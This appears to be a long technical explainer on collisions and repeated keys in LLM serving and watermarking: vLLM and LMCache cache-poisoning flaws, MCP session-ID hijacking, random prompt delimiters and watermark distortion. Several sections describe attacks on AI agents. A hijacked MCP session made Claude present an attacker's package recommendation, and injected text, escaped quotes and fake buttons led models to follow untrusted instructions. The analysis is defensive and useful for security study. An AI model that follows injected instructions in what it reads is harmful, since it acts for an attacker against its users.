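vLLM's hashes were still hard to predict, but only by accident. The first block has no predecessor, so vLLM used `None`, Python's marker for a missing value, in place of the previous hash. Older versions of Python calculated `hash(None)` from the marker's address in memory, which usually changed each time the program started. Python 3.12 made it a constant. Anyone could then work out the hash of any prompt on their own computer.

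The vLLM developers' advisory, which CIRCL's *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (2025) reproduces, warns that an attacker could fill the cache with a prompt known to collide with one that other people use. The attacker would need access to the same server and would have to know the other prompt exactly, up to the end of the colliding block. The attack would also depend on timing, because a popular prompt is usually in the cache already, and the attacker's request would then probably reuse the genuine numbers instead of replacing them.

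OSV's *CVE-2025-25183* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates the severity as low, at 2.6 out of 10. The score assumes that the attack is highly complex, that the attacker has some access to the service, and that a victim has to do something, such as send the targeted prompt. It also assumes a limited effect on the integrity of answers and none on confidentiality.

vLLM's developers fixed the flaw in version 0.7.2, released in February 2025, by starting each chain of hashes with a value that changes every time the program runs. They kept the built-in hash function. The database entry lists no workaround for older versions, although turning prefix caching off would presumably have avoided the problem.

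Accidental collisions were always unlikely. The advisory estimates one per trillion requests for a cache that holds 50,000 prompts of 300 tokens each, and a birthday calculation gives about the same rate. With 16-token blocks, such a cache holds about 940,000 blocks, and each new prompt adds about 19 to compare with them. That makes roughly 18 million pairs per request, each with a 1 in 2^64 chance of matching. At a million requests a day, the expected time to a collision is more than 2,700 years.

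### Why a deliberate collision can be cheap

When the starting value is constant, an attacker can search for a collision without sending the server any requests. The same collision works against every server with the affected software and the same model. When the starting value is random and secret, the attacker can't calculate the hash of either prompt, and a restart changes every hash.

If Python's 64-bit hash behaved like a random function, an attacker would need about 1.3 × 10^19 attempts to match the hash of a given prompt, or 5 billion if they could choose both prompts, perhaps by publishing a template for others to use. But if a hash function isn't designed to resist attack, an attacker may be able to calculate a collision directly instead of searching blindly.

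Collisions in Java's standard hash for text can be found without a search. The hash starts from zero and, for each character, multiplies the running total by 31 and adds the character's numeric code. "Aa" and "BB" both give 2,112, because replacing "A" with "B" adds 31 and replacing "a" with "B" subtracts 31. Joining ten blocks, each either "Aa" or "BB", gives 1,024 different strings with the same hash.

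Changing the starting value doesn't help in this example, because it adds the same amount to both totals. A random starting value therefore protects a system only if the hash function mixes it thoroughly with the rest of the input. Python's method for sequences of numbers mixes better than Java's, because it also rotates the bits at each step. But every step is reversible, so an attacker who knows the starting value could in principle search forwards from it and backwards from the target hash until the two searches meet. This meet-in-the-middle search would reduce the work of matching one given prompt from about 2^63 steps to about 2^32 in each direction.

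vLLM's developers did not publish a working collision or an estimate of its cost, so it isn't clear how practical the attack was. They acknowledged in the advisory that a function such as SHA-256, a widely used cryptographic hash, would be the best defence, but expected it to use more time and memory.

### What vLLM offers now

SHA-256 added little time. In *Avoiding hash collisions in prefix cache*, a discussion on vLLM's forum, a developer reported that hashing 50,000 tokens on an Apple M2 processor took 3.64 milliseconds with SHA-256 and 0.83 with the built-in function. vLLM added SHA-256 as an option in version 0.8.3. An earlier edition of vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* estimated that it added about 6 milliseconds for 50,000 tokens and advised operators to use it if several customers shared a server. SHA-256 has been the default since version 0.11.

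Operators can now choose between four settings:

| Setting | Hash length | Cryptographic? | Same hash across software versions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sha256` (default) | 256 bits | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| `sha256_cbor` | 256 bits | Yes | Yes |
| `xxhash` | 128 bits | No | Not guaranteed |
| `xxhash_cbor` | 128 bits | No | Yes |

The xxHash settings are faster, and at 128 bits an accidental collision is extremely unlikely. But the extra length gives no assurance against someone who exploits the function's structure to cause a collision deliberately. vLLM warns that collisions could leak private information between customers.

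vLLM also lets each request include a cache salt, a value that goes into the hash of the first block and so affects the whole chain. Only requests with the same salt can share stored numbers. The salt's main purpose is to stop a timing attack, in which an outsider sends a likely prompt and infers from a fast reply that someone else has already used it.

Unlike most salts, this one has to be secret. If an operator used customer names as salts and let callers choose which salt to send, an attacker could enter another customer's name. A long random salt for each customer avoids this. Customers with different salts can't share the numbers for a common set of instructions, so the server has to calculate them once for each customer, although the documentation describes the protection as having no effect on performance.

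### Collisions between images

vLLM replaces each image in a prompt with a row of identical placeholder tokens. Two prompts that ask "What's in this image?" about different images of the same size can therefore contain exactly the same tokens, and only the image hash distinguishes them.

In May 2025, vLLM's developers disclosed that this hash covered only a picture's raw pixel data, not its dimensions or colour format. According to OSV's *GHSA-c65p-x677-fgj6* (2025), a 30-by-100-pixel picture could therefore have the same hash as a 100-by-30 one. Some formats store a number for each pixel and a separate table that assigns a colour to each number, so changing the table can change the whole picture without changing the pixel data.

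SHA-256 would not have helped, because any hash function gives the same result for the same input. An attacker also did not have to search for a match. The flaw affected versions from 0.7.0 until the fix in 0.9.0. Its severity score was 4.2, higher than that of the earlier flaw, although the mistake was simpler.

A similar problem appeared in LMCache, a program that stores and reuses the same kind of numbers for vLLM. It shortened every image identifier to 16 bits, which leaves only 65,536 possible values. For some identifiers, it calculated a full SHA-256 hash and kept only the first two bytes. VulDB's report *LMCache 729ff73 Cache poisoning*, submitted in May 2026, gives averages of 258 and 265 images before the first collision in two tests. The expected average is 321. The report doesn't give the number of runs, so the difference may be chance.

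The reporter rated the flaw 7.4 (high), assuming that anyone could exploit it over a network. OSV's *CVE-2026-10813* (2026) scores it only 1.1, on a newer version of the scale, and describes a difficult attack that requires local access. Both scores measure the danger from an attacker, but LMCache could also give wrong answers without one. A busy service that asked the same question about pictures of the same size would probably mix up two of them within the first few hundred. The flaw affects versions 0.3.1 to 0.5.4, and version 0.5.5 fixes it.

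### Session identifiers that recur

AI agents often connect to other programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server offers tools and data, such as web search or file access, to AI applications that connect to it as clients. In older versions of the protocol, a server could give each client a session identifier and use it to decide where to send its replies.

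JFrog's *CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack* (2025) describes a flaw in oatpp-mcp, which adds MCP to a C++ web framework. The server used the memory address of each session's data as the session's identifier. When a session ends, its memory is freed, and a later session often gets the same address. An attacker could open and close many sessions, record their identifiers and wait for the server to assign them to other users. The identifiers' 64-bit length offered little protection because the server kept reusing the same few addresses.

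With a valid identifier, the attacker could send requests that the server treated as the victim's, and the server sent its replies to the victim's application. Many applications check that a reply carries the expected event number, but these numbers often just count upwards, so an attacker can send several replies with low numbers until one matches. JFrog, a software security company, demonstrated this with a test server that recommended Python packages. When a user asked Claude for an image-processing package, Claude presented the attacker's choice instead of the server's genuine answer.

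The attacker controls only the request, so the damage depends on what the server's tools can be made to return. A server that only reports the time is of little use to an attacker, but one that passes on stored prompts or recommends software is more dangerous, especially if the agent can act on the reply without asking the user.

The attack also requires network access to the server and a connection that uses HTTP with server-sent events. JFrog's formal advisory, *JFSA-2025-001494691* (2025), rates the flaw 6.8, or medium. As published in October 2025, the advisory listed every version as affected and offered no mitigation.

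The newer protocol specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), recommended that identifiers be unique and cryptographically secure. JFrog slightly overstates this as a requirement, since the specification used the word "SHOULD", which marks a recommendation in technical standards. JFrog recommends at least 128 bits of entropy from a secure generator. An attacker making a million guesses a second against a million active sessions would then need about 7 × 10^18 years for an even chance of finding one.

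The protocol has since removed sessions, which its changelog lists as a major change in the version of 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that needs to remember something between requests now returns a handle, such as a shopping basket's identifier, and the model includes it in later requests. Servers on older versions are still exposed to the old risk.

Guessable handles can fail in the same way. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal behind the change, recommends that servers check the user's authorisation with every request, because handles will end up in chat logs and other agents' prompts. A server without user accounts can't do this, so anyone who presents the handle gets access. Alexander advises such servers to generate handles with at least 128 bits of secure randomness and make them expire.

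This advice is not binding, and the proposal's own example of a basket handle is `bsk_a1b2c3`. Its six lower-case letters and digits allow at most about 31 bits of entropy. A developer who copied this format for a server without user accounts would create handles that an attacker could find by trial and error.

### Random delimiters in prompts

An agent's prompt often combines the operator's instructions with untrusted text, such as emails and web pages. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions in that text for the model to follow. Many developers put delimiters, such as a pair of brackets, around the untrusted text and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them. If the delimiters are always the same, an attacker can include the closing one in the text, so that whatever follows seems to come from the operator.

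Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, propose choosing the delimiters at random from a list for each request. If the list has n pairs and the attacker knows all of them, one guess is right with probability 1/n. A wrong guess can still succeed, because the model may follow the malicious instruction anyway. If that happens with probability p, the attack succeeds with probability

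P = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n)p.

With 100 pairs and a p of 5%, this gives 5.95%. With 1,000 pairs and a p of 1%, it gives about 1.1%. Most of that improvement comes from the lower p, as the results for a constant p of 5% show:

| Pairs on the list | Chance that one attempt succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 14.5% |
| 100 | 5.95% |
| 1,000 | 5.1% |
| Too many to guess | 5% |

Even a 128-bit random delimiter would leave the attacker with a 5% chance of success. At a success rate of 5.95%, an attacker who made 12 independent attempts would probably succeed at least once.

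The formula also assumes one guess per attempt. An attacker who knows the list could put several closing delimiters in the same text to raise the chance of including the right one, so a short public list gives less protection than the table suggests. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (2026) addresses a related weakness, in which a model repeats its delimiter in a reply and the attacker uses it in a later request. The paper proposes generating a new delimiter for every request, so that a leaked one is useless afterwards.

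Wang and colleagues tested their method with 1,200 attacks on an agent that summarised text. The attacks succeeded 1.83% of the time with GPT-3.5, 1.92% with GPT-4, 4.28% with DeepSeek-V3 and 8.17% with Llama 3. The paper's claim that the method stops over 98% of attacks across models is therefore true only of the two GPT models. All four models are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

In the tests, a delimiter's appearance also affected how well it worked. Delimiters of ten or more characters did better than shorter ones, and explicit labels such as "BEGIN" helped. Emoji delimiters never brought the attack success rate below 10%, perhaps because the model processed them as decoration. These differences are unrelated to predictability, since a randomly chosen emoji can be just as hard to guess as a labelled line of symbols and still have less influence on the model.

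Ordinary software can enforce a boundary because its code treats everything between two markers as data, but a language model processes the markers as tokens that influence what it writes next. A secret delimiter stops an attacker from reproducing the exact marker, but the model may still follow an instruction in the untrusted text or treat something else as the end of that text.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested the second possibility in 157 cases, using attacks that didn't require guessing a secret. In some cases, the attacker's text contained a quotation mark that was marked as ordinary text under the rules of JSON, a common data format. The models often mistook it for the end of a field, which a program that reads JSON would not have done, and the attacks succeeded 31% to 43% of the time, depending on the model. In tests with web pages, the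 attacker added a fake button with the same identifier as a real one, and 33% to 100% of attacks succeeded.

Many published tests of delimiters don't measure whether an attacker can guess them. *RAISED* (2026), for example, uses the delimiters from AgentDojo, a popular set of security tests for agents. These are always « and », placed around untrusted text. Such a test measures how often fixed delimiters work, but not whether random ones would be safer.

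Changing the untrusted text itself can work better than marking its edges. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) found that delimiters reduced the success rate of attacks, but that spreading a marker throughout the text reduced it much further. In tests of GPT-3.5 on summarising and question answering, encoding the whole text so that it no longer looked like ordinary language cut the success rate to zero or nearly zero. But the model must decode the text accurately, so encoding can make a less capable model worse at its task.

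## Why text watermark keys repeat

Watermark keys repeat because the software makes each key from something in the text, such as the preceding words, and the same words recur. It has to use the text because the detector has no record of the keys and must work them out again. A server does keep a record of which session got which identifier, so it can give every session a new one.

A key collision occurs when two sampling steps use the same watermark key and therefore the same random numbers. Some researchers use "watermark collision" for a different problem, in which two watermarks overlap in one text, for example because one watermarked model has paraphrased another's output.

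### Three ways to make a key

Wu and colleagues distinguish three ways to make watermark keys from a fixed secret key. In the table, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

| What the software combines with the secret key | Maximum number of keys | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The last n tokens | Vⁿ | 6 × 10^18, if V is 50,000 and n is 4 |
| The token's position in the text | The model's maximum text length | 10,000 to 1 million |
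| An entry from a fixed list of n₀ keys | n₀ | 10,000, if the provider chooses a list of that length |

With a fixed list, the software picks a random starting point for each text and works through the list from there, returning to the beginning when it reaches the end. If a text is longer than the list, the software samples the remaining tokens without a watermark. If the list has 10,000 keys and each text has 500 tokens, there is about an even chance that at least two out of four texts use overlapping stretches of the list. Outsiders can detect such a list by querying the model.

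The figure for positions is misleading. Every text starts at position 1, so the second text repeats the first one's keys from the first token. Wu and colleagues attribute this method to Christ and colleagues, but Guo and colleagues describe Christ and colleagues' scheme as using an unpredictable opening passage of each text to seed the rest. That would give different texts different keys, but it makes the watermark fragile, because changing the opening changes every later key. In a related design that Guo and colleagues tested, inserting or deleting one token removed the watermark from 76 positions on average, compared with 4.4 when the keys came from the previous four tokens.

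### Why language runs out of contexts early

The last-n-tokens method repeats keys sooner than it would if all contexts were equally likely, because most possible contexts are gibberish that no model would write, and the rest are far from equally likely. With 6 × 10^18 equally likely four-token contexts, the birthday rule would give an even chance of a repeat after about 3 billion tokens.

If the phrase "at the end of" accounted for one in every 20,000 four-token contexts, that phrase alone would give an even chance of a repeat within about 34,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novella. Real text has many common phrases, so repeats begin much sooner. A larger vocabulary barely reduces repeats, because it mostly adds contexts that nobody uses.

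Repeats are most common when a model answers the same question several times. Guo and colleagues generated ten answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems, in a fixed format, and recorded which four-token contexts had already appeared in another answer to the same problem. Only 53% of positions had a new context. If contexts were random, ten answers of 1,000 tokens each would have less than a one in 100 billion chance of containing any repeat.

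In the version that Wu and colleagues describe, the software computes the key from whatever tokens the answer already contains when there are fewer than n. The first token has nothing before it, so every answer starts with the same key. Keys can still repeat if the software takes the missing tokens from the prompt, because chat software usually ends every prompt with the same formatting tokens.

Longer contexts repeat less often, but they make the watermark easier to damage. If each key depends on the last n tokens, changing one token can spoil the score of that token and the n after it. Providers therefore tend to use short contexts and accept some repeats.

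### Three levels of distortion-freeness

Wu and colleagues separate three versions of the promise that a watermark is distortion-free, which differ in how much text they cover:

| Level | What keeps its original probability, averaged over keys |
|---|---|
| Step-wise distortion-free | Each single token |
| Weakly distortion-free | Each complete text |
| Strongly distortion-free | Every combination of texts, however many the model writes |

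*Unbiased Watermark for Large Language Models* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a watermark that meets the first standard but not the second. A model writes a string of digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the software uses the same watermark key at every step, the model writes either all zeros or all ones, which it would almost never do without a watermark. The watermark is still step-wise distortion-free because, averaged over keys, each digit is 0 half the time.

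Using each key only once within a text solves this problem and makes the watermark weakly distortion-free, but the next text can still use the same keys. Each text then has the right probabilities on its own, but the two are no longer independent. In the earlier example, the model gives "water", "wine" and "milk" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Two independent answers would both be "milk" 4% of the time. If both use Gumbel-max sampling with the same key, they always match, so both are "milk" 20% of the time.

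Wu and colleagues find that the existing distortion-free watermarks they examined are all weakly but not strongly distortion-free.

### Why the strongest level is impossible when keys repeat

Wu and colleagues also prove that no design can do better while keys repeat, unless it leaves the text unwatermarked. Their proof needs only one prompt, one token and two answers that share a key.

Let P be the probability that the model gives to some token, and let X be the probability that the watermarked model gives it under a particular key. Because the watermark is distortion-free at each step, the average of X over all keys is P. For a given key, both answers contain the token with probability X², so averaged over keys the probability is

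E[X²] = P² + Var(X),

where Var(X) is the variance of X, a measure of how much it changes from key to key. Two independent answers from the original model would both contain the token with probability P². A strongly distortion-free watermark must match that, so the variance must be zero. But then every key leaves the probabilities exactly as they were, and there is no watermark to detect.

The variance therefore gives the detector something to measure, but it also makes texts with the same key resemble each other. The size of each effect depends on the watermark's sampling method. Hu and colleagues introduced γ-reweight, the method described earlier that discards the lower half of a shuffled line of tokens. In the three-word example, it gives "milk" a probability of 0.4 in half of the possible orders and 0 in the others. Two answers that share a key therefore both use "milk" 8% of the time,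 compared with 4% without a watermark and 20% with Gumbel-max.

Wu and colleagues measure the bias under a repeated key by how little the watermarked probabilities overlap with the original ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Gumbel-max and the line-based sampler, the bias is 1 − ΣP², summed over all tokens, which gives 0.62 in the three-word example. For γ-reweight, the bias in the same example is 0.43, because the method still chooses randomly among the tokens that remain. If one token has a probability of 0.99, the Gumbel-max bias falls to about 0.02, but there is then almost no watermark signal to detect.

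*Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from single tokens to whole answers. A detectable watermark must change the distribution of answers under at least some keys. If one of those keys stays fixed, a statistical test can detect the change almost with certainty, given enough answers to the same prompt.

Their experiments show why ordinary quality tests miss the problem. They had a model translate 1,000 passages once each and scored the results with BLEU, which compares a translation with a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 20.2 without a watermark and 20.4 with SynthID-Text, a negligible difference. They then translated ten passages 1,000 times each and compared the average scores for each passage. Two sets of unwatermarked translations differed by an average of 0.12 points, while translations with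 SynthID-Text differed from unwatermarked ones by an average of 2.53.

A fixed key can favour good translations of one passage and bad translations of another. These effects roughly cancel out over many passages, so SynthID-Text didn't necessarily make the translations worse overall. But they don't cancel out for someone who keeps asking for a new translation of the same passage.

The proof assumes that keys repeat. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a method with unlimited keys could still be strongly distortion-free, if someone found such a method that a detector could use.

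### Why more secret keys are not a free remedy

A provider could have many secret keys and use a different one for each text. The detector would then have to try them all, because nothing in the text reveals which one the provider used. By the formula given earlier, 1 − (1 − p)^M, even a very strict false positive rate p of one in a million per key doesn't stay strict for long as the number of keys, M, grows:

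| Secret keys | Unmarked texts flagged at p = 10⁻⁶ | Text needed to keep the overall rate at 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 1× |
| 10 | 0.001% | 1.2× |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.6× |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 2.0× |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 2.2× |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the number of secret keys must stay finite, because with unlimited keys and a fixed threshold the detector would flag every text. However, a provider can raise the threshold as it adds keys. The last column gives the approximate amount of text needed for an even chance of detection at the higher threshold, compared with a single key. This amount grows slowly with the number of keys, so a large number could work for a long essay, but not for short answers. Testing a million keys also takes a million times as much computation as testing one.

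Using even ten keys makes watermarks in short texts harder to detect. In tests on mathematics answers from Qwen2.5-7B, Guo and colleagues detected the watermark in 51.6% of answers when all of them used one secret key, but in only 33.1% when each of the ten answers to a problem had its own key. The overall false positive rate was 1% in both cases, so the ten-key detector had to use a higher threshold for each key.

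The software also has to assign keys carefully. If it picks one of 16 secret keys at random for each of ten answers, there is a 97% chance that at least two answers get the same key.

Bahri and Wieting (2024), in *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models*, describe the same trade-off for a watermark that customers can add to someone else's model. Their software samples several candidate passages from the model, scores them with a secret key and keeps the one with the highest adjusted score. Using a fresh key for every calculation would remove the dependence between repeated phrases but make detection impossible. As a compromise, they suggest drawing keys from a limited set, and note that the detector would have to test every key in it.

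### The beta-watermark

Wu and colleagues designed the beta-watermark to keep the repeats but reduce the effect of each one. Like γ-reweight, it shuffles the tokens along a line, but instead of discarding the lower half, it gives that half a total probability of β and the upper half 1 − β. The method is the same as γ-reweight when β = 0, and it leaves the original probabilities unchanged when β = 0.5, so there is no watermark.

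Suppose the order is "water", "wine", "milk", so that "water" fills the lower half. γ-reweight would rule out "water". With β = 0.2, "water" keeps a probability of 0.2, while "wine" gets 0.48 and "milk" gets 0.32. As with γ-reweight, the average over all orders is correct.

The definition sets an exact tradeoff between signal and bias. Raising β from 0 multiplies every change in probability by 1 − 2β. At β = 0.25, each change is halved, and so is the detector's average gain per token, so it needs about four times as much text for the same confidence. The variance falls to a quarter of its value at β = 0. In the three-word example, two answers generated with the same key would have the same word about 46% of the time, compared with 68% under γ-reweight and 38% with no watermark.

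Wu and colleagues tested the method by generating 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and measuring how far the average score for each prompt differed from the unwatermarked model's. The table shows their results for translation, in BLEU points. Two unwatermarked runs differed by 0.77 points by chance, so the third column subtracts that amount. The detection rates come from a separate text-generation test with a false positive rate of 1%.

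| Watermark | Average difference per prompt | Difference beyond chance | Texts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 5.64 | 4.87 | Not reported |
| Beta-watermark, β = 0 (γ-reweight) | 1.24 | 0.47 | 95% |
| β = 0.1 | 1.03 | 0.26 | 89% |
| β = 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 71% |
| β = 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 41% |

Raising β from 0 to 0.3 removes about 80% of the remaining bias, but more than half of the watermarked texts then go undetected. A β of 0.1 seems a better compromise, since it removes almost half of the bias and lowers the detection rate by about six percentage points.

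However, most of the improvement over Gumbel-max comes from γ-reweight, which already removes 90% of the bias at β = 0. Wu and colleagues also contributed a detector that scores each token by its place in the shuffled order. It needs only the text and the secret key, whereas Hu and colleagues' detector for γ-reweight also needs the prompt and access to the model.

The same experiment included the red-green watermark, which is not meant to be distortion-free. At its strongest setting, δ = 2, its translation scores differed from the unwatermarked model's by 3.78 points per prompt, compared with 5.64 for Gumbel-max. When someone asks the same question many times, a watermark that is distortion-free in theory can therefore change the results more than one that alters the probabilities by design.

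### Skipping contexts that have already appeared

Watermarking software can avoid repeating keys by keeping a history of contexts and leaving a token unwatermarked whenever its context is already in the history. In the version by Hu and colleagues, the software adds each new context to the history, hashes that context with the secret key and uses the hash to watermark the token.

The software then uses each watermark key at most once for as long as the record lasts. If the record covers ten texts, the ten together have the same distribution as ten unwatermarked texts, assuming the hash function behaves like a random function. This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, because no key is reused.

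Hu and colleagues say that contexts rarely repeat within a text in practice. That may be true of a single text with long contexts, but it can't be assumed across several answers to the same prompt, given the 53% figure from Guo and colleagues. How long the software keeps the record therefore matters a great deal.

SynthID-Text uses the last four tokens as its context. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, define a record of the contexts used in the last K responses, where K can be anything from 1 to infinity. They set K to 1 in most experiments, so the software discards the recorded contexts after each response. This makes the watermark weakly distortion-free. They acknowledge that this setting reduces the variety between responses, but say that a longer record can make the watermark harder to detect and take more computation.

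Increasing K slightly would help a busy public service little. K counts responses in the order the system produces them, so thousands of other people's responses may come between two answers to the same user. To cover both answers, the provider would need either a very long record shared between servers or a separate record for each user or request.

Google's live test could not have revealed the loss of variety, because users rated one response at a time. Dathathri and colleagues compared ratings of about 20 million Gemini responses, with and without the watermark, and found no significant difference in the share of thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This supports the claim that single responses are as good as before, but provides little evidence about whether a second response differs enough from the first.

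### What skipping costs the detector

If a context repeats within one text, the detector can identify the repeat and leave it out of the score. But the detector has only the text it is scoring, so it can't exclude a token that the generator left unwatermarked because its context had appeared in a different text. It scores that token as if it were watermarked, which adds only noise.

Guo and colleagues give a simple formula for the loss. If a fraction ω of the scored tokens carries the watermark, the detector's standardised score is about

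z = ωμ√n,

where n is the number of scored tokens and μ is the average gain from each watermarked one. With ω at 53%, the detector needs about 3.6 times as much text to reach the same score as it would if every token were watermarked.

In the mathematics test, sharing one record across the ten answers reduced detection from 51.6% to 28.6%, slightly below the 33.1% for ten separate secret keys. The ranking depends on the task. On trivia questions with another model, Ministral-3-8B, detection was 56.1% with the shared record and 53.4% with separate keys.

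Guo and colleagues designed SOLO to leave fewer tokens unwatermarked. It makes each key from the last two tokens and two "anchors", one from the ten tokens before those two and the other from the twenty before those ten. A hash function assigns a number to every token in the vocabulary, and each anchor is the lowest-numbered token in its range. Two answers share a context only if the last two tokens and both anchors match, which is much less likely than sharing a four-word phrase. A small edit usually leaves the anchors unchanged, because it rarely adds or removes the lowest-numbered token.

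The table compares SOLO with ordinary contexts of different lengths on the mathematics test. In every case, the ten answers shared a record, and the false positive rate was 1%.

| Context | Tokens that carry the watermark | Answers detected | Detected after random replacement of 10% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 2 tokens | 36% | 18.4% | 10.5% |
| Last 4 tokens | 53% | 28.6% | 12.9% |
| Last 8 tokens | Not reported | 39.9% | 10.6% |
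| SOLO | 68% | 37.1% | 14.6% |

Eight-token contexts work best on unedited answers but lose most of their advantage when someone changes a few words. SOLO does nearly as well on unedited answers and best on edited ones, though it still misses more than 60% of unedited answers and 85% of edited ones. SOLO's record also covers only the answers to one request. If two people separately ask the same question, the provider uses the same secret key for both, and their answers can use the same watermark keys.

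## How repeated keys make separate answers agree

Many applications ask a language model the same question several times and compare the answers. Even without an attacker, shared watermark keys can make the answers agree when the model is uncertain. In a recent preprint, Guo and colleagues measured this effect in vLLM's built-in watermark and compared remedies, including SOLO, which they designed.

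### Why applications ask more than once

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 and "Sydney" 0.3. A single answer is wrong 30% of the time. If an application draws ten independent answers, takes the majority and settles ties at random, it is wrong about 10% of the time. Researchers call this method self-consistency.

Other applications generate several candidates and use a test or a scoring program to pick the best. Some treat disagreement as a warning, because a vote of seven to three suggests less certainty than a unanimous one. Semantic entropy measures this disagreement after grouping answers that mean the same thing.

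All these methods need independent answers, since ten copies of one answer contain no more information than one. Distortion-free watermarks don't guarantee independence when keys repeat, as the previous section showed.

### How a shared phrase brings answers back together

According to Guo and colleagues, vLLM's Gumbel-max watermark by default takes its context from the last four tokens of the answer and ignores the prompt. At the first token, all ten answers therefore have the same key and the same probabilities, so they begin with the same token. That gives them the same context for the second token, and so on.

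The answers stay identical until a four-token context repeats within the answer and vLLM uses ordinary random sampling for the next token. Most short answers end before this happens. Changing the request's seed shouldn't make the answers differ before then, because the watermark replaces the random numbers that the seed would generate.

Longer answers can follow different reasoning but often introduce their conclusions with the same phrase, such as "The final answer is". If each word is one token, the phrase fills the whole context, so the reasoning before it no longer affects the key. Every answer then gets the same random numbers for the next token, where the conclusion begins. Guo and colleagues call such a phrase a template funnel. Answers in JSON have the same problem, because the same field name comes before each conclusion.

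In the Australian example, suppose the key assigns the random number 0.40 to "Canberra" and 0.80 to "Sydney". Gumbel-max sampling compares 0.40^(1/0.7) ≈ 0.27 with 0.80^(1/0.3) ≈ 0.48 and picks "Sydney". This happens in all ten answers, so the application gets a unanimous vote for the wrong city.

The shared phrase has to fill the whole context. Guo and colleagues tested this with a simulated model that wrote 12 random tokens, then a fixed phrase, then one of three possible answers. The answers always matched when the phrase was four tokens long, but with three tokens they matched hardly more often than independent answers.

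Different reasoning can also change the probabilities at the deciding token, and a match is then likely rather than certain. Let D be half the sum of the differences between the two sets of probabilities. The answers match with a probability of at least

(1 − D)/(1 + D).

If there are only two possible answers, and one line of reasoning gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 while another gives it 0.5, then D is 0.2 and the lower limit on the chance of agreement is 67%. The exact chance is 80%, compared with 50% for independent answers.

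### Tests of vLLM's default watermark

vLLM uses a watermark only if the server's operator configures one. According to vLLM's documentation, the watermark then applies to every request that doesn't turn it off.

Guo and colleagues tested the watermark in vLLM 0.30 with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They used 600 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 600 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and requested ten answers to each. They ran the test with each of three secret keys, at vLLM's default temperature of 1.

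To test whether agreement predicted correctness, they calculated the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here it is the probability that a question the majority got right has a larger vote share than one the majority got wrong, with ties counting as half. At 100%, vote share separates right from wrong perfectly, and at 50% it is no better than a coin toss.

Each cell in the table gives the result without the watermark, then with it:

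| Task and format | Requests with ten identical answers | Majority answer correct | AUROC of the vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, short answer | 36% → 99.9% | 57.1% → 54.7% | 83% → 50% |
| TriviaQA, reasoning first | 2% → 88% | 63.5% → 59.4% | 87% → 52% |
| TriviaQA, JSON | 0% → 99% | 59.3% → 54.4% | 85% → 50% |
| GSM8K, plain text | 0% → 8% | 92.8% → 90.7% | 89% → 82% |
| GSM8K, JSON | 0% → 23% | 92.8% → 88.3% | 91% → 76% |

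With short trivia answers, the vote was unanimous almost every time and wrong about 45% of the time. The AUROC was 50% because nearly every comparison between two questions was a tie. Ministral-3-8B showed the same pattern as Qwen. Its share of questions with ten identical short answers rose from 5% to 99.6%, and its AUROC fell from 87% to 50%.

Template funnels explain only part of these results. In the three trivia formats, at least 88% of requests produced ten identical answers, so most answers never diverged. The funnels matter more when answers do diverge.

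The effect on plain GSM8K is much smaller. Mathematics answers are long enough to diverge from one another, and the working usually determines the result before the model writes the final phrase. If the model has just calculated 18, it will almost certainly write "18" whatever the random numbers are. The vote share still became less reliable.

The watermark doesn't make a typical single answer worse, but it removes the benefit of asking again. Guo and colleagues ran a wider test of five models on TriviaQA, using their own version of vLLM's default watermark. Without the watermark, the majority of ten answers was 5.5 percentage points more accurate than a single answer. The watermark made the majority 6.1 points less accurate, which cancels the whole gain. The chance that at least one of the ten answers was correct fell by up to 21.9 points, so a program that picks the best candidate would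 often have no good one to choose.

SynthID-Text had a weaker version of the same problem. When the models reasoned before answering trivia questions, 27% of requests produced ten identical answers. This test used the researchers' own implementation of the method, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in Google's products.

### How much agreement a shared key adds

Guo and colleagues give a formula for the probability that two answers agree:

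P(agree) = S + ρκ(1 − S).

Two independent answers agree with probability S, the sum of the squared answer probabilities. The probability that both answers have the same context when they reach the deciding token is ρ, and the probability that they then use the same random numbers is κ. If the context and the random numbers are both the same, the answers always match. Otherwise, they match with probability S.

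For "Canberra" and "Sydney", S is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. After a phrase that fills the context, ρ is 1. With a single fixed key, κ is also 1, so the two answers always agree.

vLLM also offers dual keys, a method that Sander and colleagues introduced to restore variety to Gumbel-max sampling. For each token, the software chooses at random between two secret keys, using the second with probability λ. Two answers use the same key with probability λ² + (1 − λ)². At vLLM's default λ of 0.1, this is 0.82, so the probability of agreement is 0.58 + 0.82 × 0.42, or about 0.92. Even the best setting, a λ of 0.5, removes only half of the extra agreement.

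Extra agreement also makes the vote share less reliable. With ten answers, the variance of the vote share is 1 + 9ρκ times what it would be if they were independent. Dividing ten by that number gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative:

| Keys | κ | Two answers agree | Ten answers are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed key | 1 | 100% | 1 independent answer |
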